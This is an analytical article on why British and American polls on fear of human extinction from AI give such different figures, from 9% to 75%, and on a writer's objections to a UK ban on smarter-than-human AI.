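The day TIME published the results, Chris Smith, a technology writer, attacked the idea of a ban in BGR's *Brits want to ban ‘smarter-than-human’ AI* (2025). Smith was happy with a law requiring proof of safety but thought a ban "a futile endeavor", because other countries would build the technology anyway. Even if the United States, China and the European Union all agreed to a ban, Smith expected them to fund secret projects. Smith also thought small developers could build smarter-than-human AI on their own, citing researchers who had spent less than $50 training a model that Smith considered as good as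 one of OpenAI's best. Smith added that a country with strict rules would miss out on useful products.

Smith's first point is a strong objection to a ban in Britain alone. Miotti and Wasil noted that companies based in the United States were developing the most advanced systems. But they wanted a national limit as the first step towards a treaty, with restrictions on selling advanced chips to countries that refused to join. ControlAI's 2023 question to Britons was also about a treaty.

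Secret projects are a problem for a treaty too. Miotti and Wasil answered that training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few data centres have, so inspectors could watch those centres. The $50 model weakens that answer less than it might seem, because the researchers started from existing AI models that had cost far more to make. But Miotti and Wasil conceded that better methods keep making AI more powerful for the same amount of computing. Their cap would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and the lower it fell, the more computers inspectors would have to watch.

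Whether a ban would work could easily affect whether people want one. ControlAI's published results include no figure for how many Britons would still support a ban if other countries kept building smarter-than-human AI.

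## Why do the figures for extinction fear range from 9% to 75%?

The figures vary mainly because pollsters asked different questions. When Rethink Priorities had people list causes of human extinction from memory, 9% named AI. When YouGov showed people a list of causes, 17% picked it. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) found that 19% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction. In December 2025, 75% told YouGov they were concerned about AI as an eventual threat to humanity.

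| What respondents had to do | Date | Sample | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 31 July–2 August 2024 | 1,452 adults in Great Britain | Rethink Priorities | 9% named AI |
| Pick up to three "most likely" causes of human extinction from a list | 31 May–1 June 2023 | 2,076 adults in Great Britain | YouGov | 17% picked AI |
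| Say how likely it is that AI will lead to the extinction of the human race | 14–20 September 2023 | 5,098 UK residents aged 16 and over | Ipsos | 19% likely, 18% neither, 54% unlikely, 9% don't know |
| Say how concerned they are that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 4 or 8 December 2025 | 1,287 or 1,187 UK adults | YouGov | 75% concerned (29% very, 45% somewhat), 20% not |

The wording in the last two rows is a paraphrase. YouGov ran two surveys on AI in December 2025 and did not specify which included the concern question. This makes little difference, because both samples have a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 points.

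### What each format requires of people

The 9% includes only people who thought of AI unprompted and considered it one of the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who ran the survey for Rethink Priorities, used an AI model to sort the answers into categories and then checked them by hand. They counted "robots" as AI but put vaguer answers about technology in a separate category, so they may have missed a few people who meant AI.

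Most threats got lower figures from YouGov's list than from Rethink Priorities' open question, even though people find it easier to recognise a threat than to remember one. Climate change got 38% in YouGov's poll and 58% in Rethink Priorities' survey, and pandemics got 29% and 37%. Elsey and Moss attribute this partly to the number of answers people gave. About nine in ten of their respondents listed three causes, while YouGov's typically picked about two. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, but it was only about half as high in Rethink Priorities' survey as in YouGov's poll.

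Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. A third possibility is that fewer people feared AI in mid-2024 than in the week after the Center for AI Safety's statement. But the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had asked a similar open question, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI. This format may simply tend to produce a figure of around one in ten.

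Ipsos didn't ask respondents to compare AI with other threats, so nobody was left out of its 19% for choosing another threat instead, or counted in it merely for thinking AI more likely than an asteroid strike. YouGov's 17% is similar, but the two figures could easily represent rather different groups of people.

Ipsos doesn't appear to have set a time limit either. In YouGov's 2023 survey, at most 11% thought extinction from any cause was likely in their lifetime. If the same was true of Ipsos' respondents, at least 8 of its 19 percentage points came from people who expected AI to end humanity only after their own deaths.

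The concern question was the easiest to agree with. Respondents could be concerned without thinking the threat likely, or worse than any other. They also didn't have to be thinking of extinction, because "a threat to humanity" could include a permanent loss of control to machines, a war fought with AI weapons, or a society in which nobody can tell what is true. If 54% of Britons still thought extinction by AI unlikely in December 2025, as in Ipsos' survey, then at least 29% of Britons were concerned about a threat to humanity while thinking extinction unlikely. Those views are compatible, so the 75% should not be reported as the share of Britons who expect, or even fear, extinction.

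Polls on climate change show a similar gap between question formats. The Week's *Climate change could end human race, say majority of Brits* reports a ComRes poll, taken after the Extinction Rebellion protests of spring 2019, in which 54% agreed that climate change threatened humanity with extinction. In YouGov's extinction question, 31% picked climate change in 2016 and 42% in January 2022. The protests may explain some of the difference, but asking about one threat by itself seems to produce higher figures whatever the threat.

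### Has fear grown, or did the question change?

Question wording can change the result even when the same people answer both questions. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked whether human extinction was more likely to come from technology, "e.g. artificial intelligence or nuclear weaponry", or from an environmental cause. 27% said technology and 51% said the environment. But when the same respondents chose from a list of specific causes, nuclear war was the most popular answer, at 43%. The two results are compatible because the list had several environmental threats and only two technological ones. A campaigner could still have used the survey to show either that Britons feared technology most or that they feared it much less than nature.

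A pollster has to repeat a question to measure change over time. Two of YouGov's British series can be compared with 2023: the extinction question, although the published trend for AI effectively ends in June 2023, and the first-thought question, which YouGov asked in May and again in the autumn. YouGov doesn't appear to have asked Britons the December 2025 concern question in 2023, so we can't tell from the 75% whether concern has risen since then.

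*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a YouGov question put to Britons on 10 September 2026, asked whether the possibility of AI "ending all human life" was realistic or unrealistic. This wording is much more specific than "a threat to humanity", which could include job losses or disinformation. But "realistic" is vague, because one person might call a 2% chance realistic while another might want better than even odds. The share who chose it can't be compared with the 17% or the 19% to measure a trend.

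Worry about AI in general does seem to have grown. That same month, after a week of warnings about AI's risks, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. "Impact" includes effects on jobs, which Britons were far more likely to think of first in 2023, so the headline is weak evidence about fear of extinction. As in June 2023, YouGov was also reporting on public worry when the news was full of warnings, so it would take a poll in a quieter month to show how much of the worry lasts.

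This shortage of good trend data extends beyond YouGov. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. It adds that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask.

### Being concerned and thinking it likely

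A common objection to questions about concern is that they mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1% could sensibly be very concerned, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Someone else might answer "very concerned" just to say that human extinction would be terrible.

The best test of this comes from America. In the second of its April 2023 polls there, the one that tested different wordings of the pause question, YouGov also asked about nine ways in which humanity might end, covering both how likely people thought each one was and how concerned they were about it. These are the American results for six of them:

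| Threat | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

People's concern about a cause of extinction can differ from how likely they think it is. Many Americans who thought an act of God might end the human race were not worried about it, perhaps because they trusted God's judgement or saw no point in worrying. For AI, however, the figures for concern and likelihood were almost the same. If many people had been concerned about AI only because extinction would be so bad, the figure for concern should have been well above the one for likelihood.

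That is a decent reply to the objection, but it doesn't support the British 75%, because YouGov asked the Americans about "the end of the human race", not a threat to humanity. Even likelihood figures from one country are hard to apply to the other, since 44% of Americans called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely and only 19% of Ipsos' British respondents called it likely. The countries may really differ, but 18% of the Ipsos respondents chose "neither likely nor unlikely", and some of them might have chosen "somewhat likely" without that middle option.

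The American figures also suggest that people readily say they are concerned. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats. Before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked the same people about human extinction in general, and 43% were concerned. When asked about nuclear weapons causing extinction, 66% were concerned, although anyone worried about that should also be worried about extinction in general. YouGov attributed this inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed story more convincing than the broader claim it is part of. The figure for AI was 46%, so naming AI raised concern much less than naming nuclear weapons did.

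The figure was much lower when King's College London used a stronger word than "concerned". In its April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over, 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI. The questions also differ in subject, since people can be afraid of AI without fearing for humanity. Still, most of the 75% who were "concerned" are probably not deeply worried about extinction, and the 29% who told YouGov they were very concerned are probably a better guide to how many people are.

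### Do people have a view to report?

Another objection is that most people have never thought about extinction by AI, so they make up an answer on the spot. Such answers would be easy to sway and a poor guide to how people will vote. Many Britons say they know little about AI, and the share without an opinion varies a lot between surveys. Only about 5% gave no view on YouGov's concern question. In Ipsos' survey, 27% didn't know or said neither likely nor unlikely. In the King's survey, between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each statement about AI.

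Defenders of the polls can point out that the results hold up when pollsters repeat them. In YouGov's first April 2023 poll, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Critics complained that the pause question, which warned of profound risks, had come first. So in the second poll, a few days later, YouGov moved it after the question about concern, added the eight rival threats, and counted people who thought extinction by AI was impossible as unconcerned. The result was again 46%. In Britain, the share whose first thought about AI was survival barely changed between May and October 2023.

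This shows that the order of questions did not create the American result. Individuals' views may still be unsteady, because guesses can also add up to steady totals. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, about half would get heads in each poll. A pollster would have to ask the same people again to find out how many give the same answer twice.

Changes in the answers are better evidence that respondents weren't guessing at random. YouGov found that the share naming nuclear war jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Respondents were evidently thinking about the news, though their answers fell short of settled convictions.

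The ranking of threats is also similar across question formats, and Elsey and Moss called the agreement "remarkably consistent". Britons choosing from YouGov's list in 2023 put nuclear war first, followed by climate change, pandemics, an asteroid or meteor (20%) and then AI, level with the bees dying out. In Rethink Priorities' open-ended question, war and weapons of mass destruction together came first at 75%, and environmental problems, pandemics and cosmic events such as asteroids also came ahead of AI.

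Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics ranked ahead of AI every time, so it is fairly safe to say that the British public considers AI a smaller extinction risk than those three. The rest of the order is less consistent. The order of the top two depends on how the answers are grouped, because climate change ranked above nuclear weapons when Elsey and Moss counted other kinds of war separately. The American respondents also worried more about AI than about asteroids, by 46% to 37%. The ranking doesn't show whether the share who fear AI is nearer 9% or 75%.

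### Are online panels too worried about AI?

People on opt-in panels may also be more comfortable online than the rest of the country, and weighting by age and region won't fully correct for that. The statisticians Patrick Sturgis and Jouni Kuha found in 2022 that YouGov's estimate of problem gambling in Britain was far higher than estimates from random samples, presumably because heavy gamblers are often online. Polls about AI could be skewed in the same way, since frequent users seem to worry about it more. In YouGov's second American poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

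That gap gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. If a panel had ten frequent AI users per 100 respondents in place of ten people who never use AI, it would overstate concern by 2.6 points (10% of the 26-point gap). An error of that size matters when comparing 17% with 19%, but it can't explain much of the difference between 9% and 75%. Rethink Priorities also recruited online volunteers, through the website Prolific, and got the lowest figure.

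Ipsos largely avoided the problem. It recruits its panel by drawing addresses at random, so every household has a known chance of selection, and it lends tablets and provides free data to households that are not online. It still found that about one in five people thought AI likely to cause extinction, which shows that substantial worry exists outside the volunteer panels. The result is not a direct check on YouGov, because no opt-in pollster put the same question to Britons that month.

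Ipsos also found that people who knew at least a fair amount about AI were more likely to have an opinion either way. A panel with too many well-informed people might therefore exaggerate both belief and disbelief in the risk, and include too few people who say they don't know.

### Which figure suits which argument?

Rethink Priorities wanted to know how aware the public was of AI risk, partly to judge how much outreach to do and what kind. An open question suits this purpose because a list would remind people of a risk they might not know about. Elsey and Moss concluded that the risk was "not a wholly niche issue" but concerned the public much less than nuclear weapons or climate change.

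Asking people to choose from a list is useful for arguments about priorities. Shawcroft used YouGov's January 2025 results to argue for nuclear disarmament, and a sceptic could use the same series to argue that voters have bigger fears than AI. The weakness is that respondents can give only three answers, a limit Elsey and Moss also used. Reform UK voters were the most likely to name AI, and Elsey and Moss suspected that this was because these voters were less inclined to name climate change and so had an answer left.

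Ipsos' likelihood question is the best of the four for measuring what people believe will happen. Ipsos carefully reported in a single headline that one in five thought extinction likely and that most thought it unlikely. Frontier-risk advocates can fairly say that a fifth of the public is a lot of people to expect a technology to end humanity, and sceptics can fairly reply that nearly three times as many think it unlikely.

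YouGov used the 75% figure to tell businesses that they need to reassure customers as well as get them to adopt AI. The figure suits that purpose because customers' unease matters to a company whether or not it reflects a belief about extinction. YouGov reported the figure alongside findings that 60% had little or no trust in AI to make decisions or take actions, and that 66% would never trust it with political decisions.

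The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, also relied on a concern question. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), it acknowledged that some other threats worried people more. It argued that a problem can be especially pressing because it gets too little attention, in which case a low ranking is no reason to work on something else. That is reasonable up to a point, but it means that both high and low concern can be used to argue for doing more about AI.

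80,000 Hours was discussing the American survey. The often-quoted 46% from April 2023 is the share of adults in the United States who were very concerned (19%) or somewhat concerned (27%). The 29-point gap between that figure and the 75% from December 2025 can't be read simply as a rise over time, because the country and the wording changed as well as the date.

YouGov has continued its American series, where changes are easier to interpret. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. It is unknown whether British opinion has divided in the same way. A figure can also come from an American sample even when the question matches one asked in Britain. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov put its pick-three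 extinction question to 1,128 American citizens in August 2025, and 55% chose nuclear war, the same share as in Britain in June 2023.
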